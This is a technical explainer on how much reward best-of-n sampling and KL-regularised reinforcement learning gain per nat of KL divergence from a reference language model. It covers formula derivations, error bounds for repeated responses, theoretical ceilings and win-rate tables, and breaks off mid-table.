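# Reward gained per unit of KL divergence in best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning

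## What do reward and KL divergence measure?

Developers have two standard ways to get better answers from a language model after its ordinary training. In best-of-n sampling, they draw several answers to each prompt and keep the one with the highest score, or reward. In reinforcement learning, they adjust the model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Both methods change the probabilities of the possible answers, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far those probabilities have moved from the original model's. Researchers then look at how much reward a method gains for a given amount of divergence. This relationship matters for AI safety because several proposals for limiting an AI system amount to keeping it close to a distribution of behavior that people already trust.

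### A model as a distribution over responses

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response gives the probability of the whole response, so for any fixed prompt the model defines a probability distribution over complete responses. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) treats the model as a policy, the reinforcement learning term for a rule that gives each possible action a probability, where the action is the entire response.

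The reference policy is the model before optimization, treated as such a distribution. It has usually been modified since its initial training on internet text. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) started from a model already fine-tuned on human-written summaries of Reddit posts. Ziegler's group lowered the sampling temperature, which makes likely tokens even more likely, and used the altered model as the reference policy. A divergence figure is meaningful only relative to the reference policy it was measured from.

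### Proxy reward and gold reward

Reward is a number assigned to a prompt and a response. For most things people want from a language model, no one can write a program to compute it, so researchers train a reward model to predict human judgments. Stiennon and colleagues showed people pairs of summaries and asked which was better. They then modified a language model to output a single number, and trained it so that the difference between two summaries' scores matched the log odds of a person preferring the first.

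The difference between two responses' scores predicts how likely a person is to prefer one to the other. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) gives the predicted chance that a person prefers response A to response B as 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)), where Δ is A's score minus B's. A one-point lead corresponds to a 73% chance and a two-point lead to 88%. The zero point is arbitrary, and research groups set it differently. Some also rescale the scores, so a one-point gain in one paper may not equal a one-point gain in another.

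A reward model learns from a limited number of judgments and scores some responses wrongly. Researchers therefore distinguish proxy reward, the score that the optimization increases, from gold reward, the score that represents what people actually want and is used only for evaluation. Human judgment is the obvious gold standard, but collecting enough of it for careful measurement is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold standard. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. This let them compute both scores for any response at almost no cost.

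The gold model in such experiments is usually much larger than the proxy. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that this size gap imitates real conditions, in which human preferences are too complex for a network of finite size to capture. Still, Gao's group point out that their setup leaves out another gap, between the labels people give and what they intend.

### Two ways to raise the reward

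Best-of-n draws n responses from the reference policy, scores each with the proxy reward and returns the highest-scoring one. It leaves the model's weights unchanged but requires n generations for every answer. The method is crude but competitive with reinforcement learning. OpenAI reports in a post on the mathematics of best-of-n that WebGPT, a system that answered questions by browsing the web, did better with best-of-64 than with reinforcement learning.

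Reinforcement learning changes the weights, usually with a penalty for drifting from the starting point. Write ρ for the reference policy, π for the policy in training, x for the prompt, y for the response and r for the proxy reward. The standard objective is to maximize

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ ρ),

the average reward minus the KL divergence times a coefficient β. In practice, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, the reward usually arrives once, at the end of the response, while the penalty accrues token by token.

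Researchers set β in different ways. Bai and colleagues set it to 0.001 and suspected that the penalty was unnecessary, while Gao and colleagues set it to zero in most of their runs. Even without a penalty in the objective, the policy moves away from its reference, and the divergence can still be measured. In some experiments, Ziegler and colleagues chose a target divergence and adjusted β during training to reach it. An upper limit on the divergence is called a KL budget.

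### The definition, and a small example

The KL divergence of the optimized policy from the reference policy, for one prompt, is

KL(π ‖ ρ) = Σ π(y) · ln[π(y)/ρ(y)],

with the sum running over all possible responses y. In words: take the responses that the optimized policy gives, work out for each how many times more likely it has become, take the logarithm, and average. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. The result is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise.

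Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses and the reference policy gives each half the time. After optimization, the policy gives the better one 90% of the time. The better response has become 1.8 times as likely (ln 1.8 ≈ 0.588) and the worse one a fifth as likely (ln 0.2 ≈ −1.609). The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms, weighted by the new probabilities, which is 0.9 × 0.588 − 0.1 × 1.609, or about 0.37 nats. If the policy always gave the better response, the KL divergence would be ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

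An example from OpenAI helps interpret larger values. If you sample from the reference policy until a response falls in a chosen set, the divergence is minus the natural logarithm of that set's original probability. A set that originally came up once in 100 draws gives a divergence of 4.6 nats, and one that came up about once in 22,000 gives 10 nats.

KL divergence depends on the order of the two policies. With the policies swapped, the 90% example gives 0.51 nats instead of 0.37, and always choosing the better response gives infinity, because the optimized policy assigns zero probability to a response that the reference policy produces half the time. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) explains that KL(π ‖ ρ) discourages responses that are unlikely under the reference, while KL(ρ ‖ π) penalizes a policy for giving too little probability to responses that the reference supports. Ordinary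 language-model training minimizes a divergence of the second type, with the training text in place of ρ. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) calls this direction mass-covering, since the model has to leave some probability on everything in the corpus.

KL(π ‖ ρ) is the more natural choice for keeping a system near trusted behavior. A policy can stop giving bad answers with only a modest increase in this divergence, but regularly giving answers that the reference policy would almost never give increases it greatly. If the divergence is finite, the policy never gives an answer that the reference policy could not give.

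### Per response, per token and per prompt

The log probability of a response is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, so the divergence of a whole response is the sum of contributions from each position and depends on length. Ziegler and colleagues had their model continue a passage by 24 tokens and aimed for 6 nats when the goal was vivid description and 10 nats when it was positive sentiment, or 0.25 and 0.42 nats per token. At the same rates, a 500-token response would come to 125 and 208 nats. Some theoretical work therefore scales the budget with length. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026), for example, fixes an allowance per token. A figure in nats normally refers to the whole response unless the source gives a rate per token.

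Researchers usually report KL divergence as an average over a collection of prompts, according to *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025). An average of 1 nat may mean that the policy moved by 1 nat on every prompt, or that it moved by 10 nats on a tenth of the prompts and not at all on the rest. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) uses a KL budget that must hold for every prompt, which is stricter than a limit on the average.

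A real model has too many possible responses to sum over, so researchers sample responses and average the log ratios. This estimate is right on average but noisy, and it can be negative even though the true divergence never is. In the two-response example, each better response in the sample contributes +0.59 and each worse one −1.61, so ten draws give a negative total if three or more are worse, which happens about 7% of the time. Amini and colleagues reduce the noise by computing the exact divergence over all possible next tokens at each position, instead of using only the token that the model drew. For best-of-n, researchers usually calculate the divergence from n with a formula, so in a plot that compares it with reinforcement learning, the horizontal positions are calculated for best-of-n and measured from samples for reinforcement learning.

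### How to read a reward–KL plot

Each point in such a plot is one policy, with its divergence from the reference policy on the horizontal axis and its average reward on the vertical axis. The reference policy sits at zero divergence. A best-of-n curve comes from raising n. A reinforcement learning curve comes from saving the policy at intervals during training, or from repeating the training with different values of β, as *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) did. In that paper's plot, reward does not rise steadily with divergence, which the paper attributes to training noise, so single points may be unreliable.

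A method's reward–KL frontier is the highest reward it reaches at each KL divergence. Comparing two frontiers at the same divergence shows which method gains more reward. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) ranks training algorithms this way, treating KL divergence as a budget. Some plots also show a theoretical ceiling on the reward that any method can reach. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) interprets the gap between a method's point and that ceiling as reward the method could have gained but did not.

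Ziegler and colleagues published an early plot of reward against KL divergence in 2019. Stiennon and colleagues plotted human preference against KL divergence in 2020, and Bai and colleagues and Gao and colleagues published similar plots in 2022.

The horizontal axis is often the square root of the divergence. The two-response example shows why. If the better response has a reward of 1 and the worse one a reward of 0, the reference policy's average reward is 0.5.

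| Better response given | Reward gained | KL divergence (nats) | Square root of KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.1 | 0.020 | 0.14 |
| 70% | 0.2 | 0.082 | 0.29 |
| 80% | 0.3 | 0.193 | 0.44 |
| 90% | 0.4 | 0.368 | 0.61 |
| 100% | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.83 |

Doubling the gain from 0.1 to 0.2 roughly quadruples the divergence. Plotted against the square root of the divergence, the gain is close to a straight line and bends only toward the end, where little further gain is possible.

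Over much of their reinforcement learning, Bai and colleagues saw reward grow with the square root of KL divergence. They argue that a small change in the policy changes the reward in proportion to its size, because nobody had optimized the starting policy for that reward and there is no reason to expect it to be at a maximum. Divergence is at its minimum of zero at the starting policy, so it grows with the square of the change. Reward therefore grows with the square root of divergence, though the argument covers only small changes. Gao and colleagues, who adopted the square root as their measure of distance, found that proxy scores looked roughly linear in it, but a straight line did not fit the best-of-n scores well.

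Where the relation holds, the reward gained per nat falls as KL divergence grows. The first fraction of a nat yields by far the most reward per nat, and doubling the gain takes four times the KL divergence.

### Why the exchange rate matters

One reason to stay near the reference policy is that the reward model has usually been trained on responses like the ones that policy gives. On unfamiliar responses, a policy can gain proxy reward while losing gold reward. Stiennon and colleagues included a KL penalty partly to keep the new policy from producing responses unlike those the reward model had seen. Ziegler and colleagues also needed the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic, because their human judges rated only style.

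Quantilizers, a proposed kind of agent, are based on the same idea. They pick at random from the top fraction of a trusted distribution instead of searching for the single best action. But an agent that stays exactly at the reference policy is no improvement on it, and developers under pressure to ship a capable product will not keep a limit that removes most of the capability. If 1 or 2 nats of KL divergence is enough for most of the available improvement, developers can set a tight limit and lose little capability. If a useful system needs 50 nats, a limit loose enough to allow it may not restrain the system much.

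The reward gained for a given number of nats depends on how a method changes the policy. Gao and colleagues describe KL divergence as a resource, and they note that a policy can change in ways that use up divergence without affecting either reward. They also note that a very small, well-aimed change can alter the policy's behavior substantially while using little divergence.

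## How much KL divergence does best-of-n cost?

The KL divergence of best-of-n has an unusual convenience: researchers can calculate it from n alone, without computing a single log probability. The usual formula is

KL = ln n − (n−1)/n,

so keeping the best of 4 responses costs 0.64 nats and keeping the best of 64 costs 3.17. These figures apply to any language model, prompt and reward model, as long as the model practically never gives the same response twice. When it does repeat itself, the true cost is lower.

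Stiennon and colleagues published the formula in 2020, in a footnote and a table caption, without a derivation. They used it to calculate how far their best-of-n policies were from the supervised model, from 1.2 nats for n = 8 to 5.2 nats for n = 512. In 2022, Jacob Hilton and Leo Gao discussed the formula in OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, starting from a guess of ln n. Best-of-n is roughly like sampling from the top 1/n of the reference policy's responses, and restricting the reference policy to a set of responses with total probability 1/n gives a divergence of ln n. The exact divergence is lower, by less than 1 nat.

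### Deriving the formula

For a given prompt, each response has a percentile u, the probability that a new draw from the reference policy gets no higher reward. We assume that no two responses have the same reward and that each response has negligible probability. Each percentile then corresponds to one response, so we can work with percentiles instead of responses. By definition, a tenth of the reference policy's draws land in the top tenth, and the same holds for any other tenth, so its percentiles are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, with a density of 1 throughout.

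The winner of n draws has a percentile below u only if all n draws do, which happens with probability u^n. Differentiating gives the winner's density, n·u^(n−1). The reference density is 1, so this is also the density ratio, the factor by which best-of-n multiplies the probability of a response at percentile u. The ratio is highest for the best response, where it equals n, so no response becomes more than n times as likely. With n = 4, the best response becomes 4 times as likely, the median response becomes half as likely, and a response at the 10th percentile has 0.4% of its original probability.

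The KL divergence is the logarithm of this ratio, averaged over winners:

KL = ∫₀¹ n·u^(n−1) · ln(n·u^(n−1)) du.

The logarithm splits into ln n + (n−1)·ln u. The constant ln n comes straight out of the integral. What remains is the average of ln u over winners, which integration by parts gives as

∫₀¹ n·u^(n−1) · ln u du = [u^n · ln u]₀¹ − ∫₀¹ u^(n−1) du = −1/n.

Multiplying by n−1 and adding ln n gives a KL divergence of ln n − (n−1)/n. This is less than the guess of ln n, which was the log ratio of the best possible response. Most winners rank slightly below that response and have smaller log ratios, which lowers the average.

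The calculation depends only on how the reward ranks the responses. Stiennon's group point out that best-of-n is unaffected by any transformation of the reward that preserves order, so the arbitrary zero point and scale of a reward model make no difference. The quality of the reward model makes no difference either, because the formula measures only how strongly the method selects. If every possible response had a fixed random reward, best-of-64 would still move the policy by 3.17 nats without improving the responses.

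The KL divergence of best-of-n also doesn't depend on the length of the response. For best-of-64 it is 3.17 nats whether the model writes 24 tokens or 2,000, whereas the divergence of a policy trained by reinforcement learning tends to grow with length. And because the divergence of best-of-n is the same for every prompt, there are no prompts on which the policy moved much further than the average.

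### What a given n costs

| n | KL divergence (nats) | Cost of doubling n again (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.66 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 0.69 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.69 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.69 |

Going from n to 2n responses adds ln 2 − 1/(2n) nats, or about 0.69 when n is large. The divergence therefore grows logarithmically with n, while the compute required grows linearly. For large n the formula is close to ln n − 1, so a divergence of D nats takes about e^(D+1) responses, and each additional nat multiplies the number of responses by about 2.7.

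According to OpenAI, the main limitation of best-of-n is that it suits only small amounts of optimization. Stiennon and colleagues used n as high as 2,048 in one set of experiments, which gives a KL divergence of 6.6 nats. One of their reinforcement learning policies had moved 19 nats from its starting point. To move that far with best-of-n, they would have needed to sample about 485 million summaries of every post.

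The limitation is useful for anyone who wants to keep a system near its reference policy. If a developer generates at most 1,000 samples per answer, best-of-n cannot produce a KL divergence above 5.91 nats, however badly they choose the reward.

### When the model repeats itself

According to OpenAI's post, the formula requires a distribution with no point masses, meaning that no single outcome has a probability above zero. A language model's distribution consists entirely of point masses, because every response it can write is a string of tokens with a probability above zero. The formula is therefore never exact for a language model.

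Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the true KL divergence is at most ln n − (n−1)/n for every prompt and every n above 1. Researchers had previously treated this upper bound as the exact value.

The percentile scale shows why the formula overestimates the KL divergence. A response with probability p occupies an interval of width p on this scale. If the interval runs from a to b, best-of-n returns that response with probability b^n − a^n. The density n·u^(n−1) rises across the interval, and the formula includes that rise in the KL divergence. But the whole interval is one response, so a policy can change only its total probability. Replacing the density with its average over the interval lowers the KL divergence, and the formula's total error is the sum of these reductions over all responses.

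Beirami and colleagues illustrate this with a coin flip: a model with two equally likely responses, one better than the other. Best-of-n returns the worse response only if all n draws are the worse one, which has probability 2^(−n). The true divergence is

KL = ln 2 − h(2^(−n)), where h(p) = −p·ln p − (1−p)·ln(1−p).

The function h is the entropy of a biased coin. Its value shrinks to zero as n grows, so the divergence approaches but never exceeds ln 2, the KL divergence of always giving the better response.

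| n | Better response given | Formula (nats) | True KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 94% | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| 16 | 99.998% | 1.84 | 0.69 |
| 64 | practically always | 3.17 | 0.69 |

Tied rewards have the same effect as repeated responses. Suppose a program marks each answer to a math problem right or wrong, and the model gets it right 20% of the time. All right answers tie, so if best-of-n picks among them at random, it can at most restrict the policy to that 20% of responses. The divergence therefore never exceeds ln 5, or 1.61 nats, even though the formula gives 3.17 nats at n = 64 and keeps rising with n.

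### How far off the formula can be

Beirami and colleagues also give an upper bound on the error, 2n(n−1) times the sum of the squared response probabilities. That sum is the probability that two independent draws are identical. A batch of n draws contains n(n−1)/2 pairs, so the bound equals four times the expected number of identical pairs in the batch. The sum is at most δ, the probability of the most likely response, so the error is also at most 2n(n−1)·δ, and the formula is accurate whenever n²·δ is far below 1.

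Long free-form answers usually meet this condition by a wide margin. Suppose a model's most likely answer is 200 tokens long, and its tokens have a geometric mean probability of 90%. The whole answer then has a probability of 0.9^200, or about 7 in 10 billion, and the error for best-of-64 is below 0.00001 nats.

The condition guarantees accuracy, but the formula often works well without it. With 1,000 equally likely responses and n = 64, the error is only guaranteed to be at most 8 nats, more than double the formula's value, but the actual error is about 0.0002 nats. When Beirami and colleagues tried uniform distributions over 10 to 10,000 responses, the true divergence stayed close to the formula while n was well below the number of responses and leveled off around where n equaled that number. Their rule of thumb is that the error is small when n times the reference probability of the winning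 response is far below 1, and may be large when it is far above 1.

The formula can exceed the true divergence by an arbitrarily large amount. Let ε be the reference probability of the highest-reward response. The true divergence can never exceed −ln ε, the value it would have if the policy always returned that response, but the formula keeps growing with ln n. For example, if the reference model produces the best response once in 100 draws on average, the divergence cannot exceed 4.6 nats.

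The true curve can also flatten and then rise again. Beirami and colleagues constructed a case with five responses where the best has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the other four share the rest equally. At n = 100, the policy almost always returns the second-best response, and the true divergence is 1.4 nats, while the formula gives 3.6. The best response starts to turn up regularly only when n reaches the thousands, and the divergence then climbs toward its maximum of 9.2 nats.

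### Estimating the true divergence

Computing the exact divergence requires the percentile of each winning response, and for a real model nobody can rank all the responses to find it. The probability that the reference policy gives to the winner is much easier to get, since the model computes it token by token. Beirami and colleagues built an estimator from it. With ε now standing for the winner's reference probability, the estimate is

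(1−ε)^n · [ln n + (n−1)·ln(1−ε) − (n−1)/n] + [1 − (1−ε)^n] · ln([1 − (1−ε)^n]/ε).

The expression assumes that the winner is the best possible response, filling the percentiles from 1−ε to 1, and treats everything below it as continuous. The part before the plus sign is the integral from the derivation, stopped at 1−ε. The part after it is the top response's contribution, which is its probability of winning times its log ratio. When ε is tiny, the estimate reduces to the old formula, and when n·ε is large, it approaches −ln ε. Researchers average it over several winners. In the coin-flip case with n = 4, it gives 0.50 nats, while the true value is 0.46 and the old formula gives 0.64. By n = 16, the estimate is nearly exact.

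If ε is the probability of the highest-reward response, the expression is a proven upper bound on the divergence. In practice, a developer sees only the winner of each batch, which may not be the best response the model could give. Beirami and colleagues conjecture that the average estimate is an upper bound even then. This held in tens of thousands of randomly generated cases, but they have not proved it. The estimate can also be noisy if a rare, high-scoring response appears in some batches and not in others. Because the estimate never exceeds the old formula, the old formula is safer for anyone who needs a guarantee.

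The estimator was tested on an instruction-tuned version of Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, using four prompts from the public Alpaca collection. The prompts asked for the capital of France, the function of a computer motherboard, three tips for staying healthy, and a yes/no question made from a sentence about rain. On the two prompts with the least varied answers, including the one about France, the formula was already well above the proven bound at around n = 20, while the estimator stayed close to that bound. This is expected because a model that names Paris in nearly the same words every time does not produce 20 different candidates in 20 draws.

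These tests show that the error occurs in real models, but they are weak evidence of its typical size. Beirami and colleagues describe the prompts as cherry-picked. In the main test, the reward was the response's log-likelihood under the reference policy, so the best response was also the most likely one, which makes the error large. They saw similar trends when they rewarded short responses instead, but short responses tend to be likely too. A learned reward model that favors full, detailed answers would probably give a smaller error.

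### What the correction means for published plots

When a plot uses the formula to position best-of-n, as Gao and colleagues' did, any error places the points too far to the right. The measured rewards are unaffected, so the true curve reaches each reward at the same divergence or a lower one. Beirami and colleagues therefore call the published tradeoffs "conservative". In their coin-flip case, as n grows, best-of-n approaches a win rate of 75% and a divergence of 0.69 nats (without ties the win rate would be n/(n+1)). A plot based on the formula would wrongly show the divergence continuing to grow while the win rate stayed near 75%.

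The correction therefore does not overturn any finding that best-of-n gains more reward than reinforcement learning at equal divergence. A finding that reinforcement learning gains more is worth rechecking if the responses were short or predictable. For long, open-ended answers, the correction is probably too small to see on a plot.

The choice of reference policy also matters, because the formula measures KL divergence from whatever distribution produced the samples. Stiennon and colleagues sampled their candidate summaries at a temperature of 0.7, so their figure of 3.2 nats for n = 64 is the divergence from the model at that temperature. It leaves out the divergence between that policy and the same model at temperature 1. A lower temperature also makes repeated responses more common.

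An upper bound is enough for keeping within a KL budget, because the true divergence cannot exceed it. Best-of-64 stays within 3.17 nats for every prompt and reward model, and this can be checked from n alone. Beirami and colleagues suggest that compliance or risk teams could use such a guarantee to show that a deployed system has not drifted too far from a reference policy they consider safe. The guarantee covers one selection per response, so a developer who selects block by block as the model writes has to add up the KL divergence from every block.

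### Continuous outputs and other measures of distance

Beirami and colleagues assumed a finite set of responses with distinct rewards. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, extended the bound with a different proof, which starts from n independent draws from an exponential distribution. A suitable non-decreasing function turns each draw into a reward distributed like the reference policy's rewards. Because the function preserves order, it turns the largest draw into the highest of the n rewards.

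The proof then uses the data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory that applying the same operation to two random quantities never increases the divergence between them. The largest of n exponential draws has a divergence of exactly ln n − (n−1)/n from a single draw, so the divergence of the best-of-n policy can be no greater. This argument also covers continuous outputs, such as images from diffusion models, and it allows ties as long as tied responses keep their relative probabilities. The formula is exact when the operation loses no information, which requires each reward to belong to a single response and the rewards to have a continuous, strictly increasing cumulative distribution.

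The data processing inequality holds for many measures of distance besides KL divergence, and Mroueh derives bounds for several of them. The numerical columns here are calculated from those formulas.

| Measure | Upper bound for best-of-n | n = 4 | n = 64 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL(π ‖ ρ) | ln n − (n−1)/n | 0.64 | 3.17 | 5.91 |
| KL(ρ ‖ π) | n − 1 − ln n | 1.61 | 58.8 | 992 |
| Total variation | n^(−1/(n−1)) − n^(−n/(n−1)) | 0.47 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
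| Chi-squared | (n−1)²/(2n−1) | 1.29 | 31.3 | 499 |
| Hellinger | 2(1−√n)²/(n+1) | 0.40 | 1.51 | 1.87 |
| Rényi, order 2 | ln(n²/(2n−1)) | 0.83 | 3.47 | 6.22 |

Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies assign to the same set of responses. At n = 64 it can reach 0.92 out of a possible 1, so two policies can have a divergence of 3.17 nats and outputs that barely overlap. Swapping the policies in the KL divergence gives a bound that grows almost in proportion to n, because best-of-n almost never gives low-ranked responses that the reference policy gives regularly.

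The Rényi divergence of order α is

D_α(π ‖ ρ) = 1/(α−1) · ln E_ρ[(π/ρ)^α],

where E_ρ is an average over the reference policy's responses. As α approaches 1 it becomes the KL divergence. Larger values of α give more weight to the responses whose probability rose the most, and in the limit only the largest density ratio counts. Mroueh's general bound is 1/(α−1) · ln(n^α/(α(n−1)+1)), which approaches ln n as α grows.

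At n = 64, the average log ratio is at most 3.17 nats and the largest is at most 4.16. In general, a policy can have a low KL divergence and still make some responses far more likely. For example, it could give a fifth of its answers to a response that the reference policy gives once in 5 million draws, keep the other responses in their original proportions, and have a divergence of only 2.6 nats. Best-of-64 has a higher KL bound, but it cannot make any response more than 64 times as likely as it is under the reference policy.

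## What is the most reward a KL budget can buy?

Suppose the reward model scores every response exactly as people would, so that proxy and gold reward are the same. Real reward models fall short of this, but the perfect case sets a limit on what any method can achieve. The goal is to find the policy with the highest average reward among all policies within K nats of the reference policy. If the reference policy's rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the largest possible gain in average reward is exactly σ√(2K), which is two standard deviations at 2 nats and four at 8 nats.

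### The tilted policy

The best policy multiplies the probability of each response by e^(r/β), then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1:

π_β(y) = ρ(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ ρ(y) · e^(r(y)/β).

This is the tilted policy, whose temperature β controls how strongly it favors high rewards. At a very high temperature it is almost identical to the reference policy, and as β approaches zero it gives only the highest-reward response. In between, each KL budget corresponds to one temperature.

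Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, prove that the tilted policy is the only policy that reaches the maximum. A short calculation explains why. Taking logarithms in the definition gives r(y) = β·ln[π_β(y)/ρ(y)] + β·ln Z. Averaging this over the responses of any policy π gives

E_π[r] = β·KL(π ‖ ρ) − β·KL(π ‖ π_β) + β·ln Z.

If another policy has the same KL divergence from the reference as the tilted policy, the first and last terms are equal for both. The middle term is zero for the tilted policy and negative for the other, so the other policy's reward is lower by β·KL(π ‖ π_β). A policy that uses less than the full budget falls short by more than this. Any policy with nearly the best reward for its budget must therefore be close to the tilted policy.

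The same β is the penalty coefficient in the reinforcement learning objective. The tilted policy maximizes that objective, so reinforcement learning would produce it if training worked perfectly. At the optimum, slightly increasing the KL budget adds β units of reward per extra nat.

Nobody can sample directly from the tilted policy of a large language model. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) point out in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that choosing even one token correctly would require a sum over every possible continuation of the text. Practical methods can therefore only approximate the tilted policy.

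### The ceiling for normally distributed rewards

The limit σ√(2K) comes from a standard result called the entropy inequality. For any function f of the responses,

E_π[f] ≤ KL(π ‖ ρ) + ln E_ρ[e^f].

This follows from the previous equation with β = 1 and f in place of r, because KL(π ‖ π_β) is never negative. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, apply it to f = t·(r − μ), where μ is the reference policy's average reward and t is any positive number. For normally distributed rewards, the average of e^f under the reference policy is e^(t²σ²/2). Dividing by t gives

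gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

The bound holds for every t, and it is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ. Both terms then equal σ√(K/2), so the bound is σ√(2K).

The tilted policy reaches this ceiling exactly. Multiplying a normal density by e^(r/β) raises its mean by σ²/β and leaves its standard deviation unchanged. The KL divergence between two normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ and means d apart is d²/(2σ²), so a budget of K nats allows the mean to rise by σ√(2K).

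When rewards are normally distributed, the maximum reward gain grows with the square root of the KL budget for policy changes of any size, not only small ones. The gain per additional nat is σ/√(2K), which is one standard deviation at a budget of 0.5 nats, half a standard deviation at 2 nats and a tenth at 50.

Mroueh shows that, with a suitable value of σ, the ceiling also applies to rewards with lighter tails than a normal distribution. He stresses that a better algorithm cannot exceed it. For example, if all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the gain is at most √(K/2).

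### What best-of-n gains for each nat

If the reference policy's rewards are normally distributed, the average gain from best-of-n, measured in standard deviations of those rewards, is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. Combining this with the KL formula gives the reward per nat at each doubling of n.

| n | KL (nats) | Gain | Ceiling at that KL | Gain per nat added by the last doubling |
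|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 2.92 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 1.13 | 1.05 |
| 8 | 1.20 | 1.42 | 1.55 | 0.69 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.77 | 1.92 | 0.54 |
| 32 | 2.50 | 2.07 | 2.23 | 0.46 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 2.34 | 2.52 | 0.40 |

The reward gained per nat drops most sharply between the first doubling of n and the second. After n = 8 it keeps falling, but slowly, and there is no point where the gains suddenly stop. Best-of-4 gains one standard deviation of reward and uses 0.64 nats. Going from n = 4 to n = 32 gains about as much again but uses another 1.86 nats, nearly three times as many.

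Best-of-n reaches 91% of the ceiling at n = 2 and 93% at n = 64. It falls short because the rewards of the selected responses vary less than those of single draws, and reaching the ceiling requires a bell curve of the original width. The tilted policy matches the gain of best-of-16 at 1.56 nats instead of 1.84. But unlike best-of-n, it has no fixed limit on how much more likely it can make a response, since e^(r/β) keeps growing with the reward.

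Best-of-n falls a little further short of the optimum if the KL budget is an average over prompts. The optimum then uses one temperature for all prompts, which gives more KL divergence to prompts whose rewards vary more. A prompt with twice the standard deviation gets four times as many nats, whereas best-of-n with a fixed n gives every prompt the same amount. If half of the prompts have a standard deviation of 1 and the other half have 3, the ceiling is 12% higher under an average budget than under an equal budget for each prompt.

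### Win rates

Win rates are easier to interpret than standard deviations and don't depend on the scale of the reward. Beirami and colleagues prove that the win rate of best-of-n against the reference policy is at most n/(n+1). If we draw n+1 responses from the reference policy, give n of them to best-of-n and keep the last as the reference policy's own response, each is equally likely to be the best, so the reference policy wins with probability 1/(n+1). Ties can only lower the win rate of best-of-n, by at most (n−1)/2 times the probability of the most likely response, which is negligible for long responses.

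*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) gives the highest win rate that any policy can reach at a given KL divergence. A policy's win rate equals the average percentile of its responses among those of the reference policy. Maximizing win rate is therefore the original problem with percentile in place of reward, and the solution is a policy tilted by percentile. The last column here comes from the paper's formulas.

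| n | KL (nats) | Best-of-n win rate | Highest possible win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 66.7% | 67.6% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80.0% | 80.4% |
| 8 | 1.20 | 88.9% | 89.0% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94.1% | 94.1% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The gap is largest at n = 2 and is always below one percentage point, so Gui and colleagues call best-of-n "essentially optimal". Their proof assumes that rewards are continuous and have no ties, which they consider a mild simplification when the model has a very large number of possible responses.

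A budget of 2 nats is thus enough to beat the reference policy in 19 out of 20 comparisons. Beyond that, each halving of the remaining losses takes about 0.69 more nats. However, win rate measures how often the optimized policy does better, not by how much. If all of the reference policy's answers to a question are about equally good, best-of-16 still wins 94% of the time, even though users would hardly notice the difference.

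### Rewards that are not normally distributed

The square-root law depends on how quickly high rewards become rare. They become rare very quickly in a normal distribution, but more slowly in an exponential one, where each additional point of reward makes a response rarer by the same factor. With exponential rewards, the average gain of best-of-n is 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n standard deviations. When n is large, this is about ln n − 0.42 and the KL divergence is about ln n − 1, so each additional nat gains one standard deviation, however many the policy has already used.

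For rewards with tails of this kind, Mroueh's ceiling is σ√(2K) + cK, where the second term is linear in the KL divergence K and c depends on the tail. He suggests that developers who want to exceed the square-root bound look for a reference model whose rewards have a heavier upper tail. Such a model occasionally produces outputs far better than its usual ones, and selection can make them common. A heavy tail can also come from errors in a proxy reward, which is much less desirable.

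At the other extreme, the reward may have a maximum. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* proves that, for continuous outcomes without ties, best-of-n equals a tilted policy exactly when rewards have a maximum and their density decays exponentially with distance below it. The gain is then 1 − 1/n standard deviations, so it cannot exceed one standard deviation, however large the KL budget.

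The next table compares the three cases. The percentages are best-of-n's gain as a share of the largest possible gain at the same KL divergence.

| n | KL (nats) | Normal | Exponential upper tail | Maximum with exponential lower tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03 (91%) | 1.08 (68%) | 0.75 (100%) |
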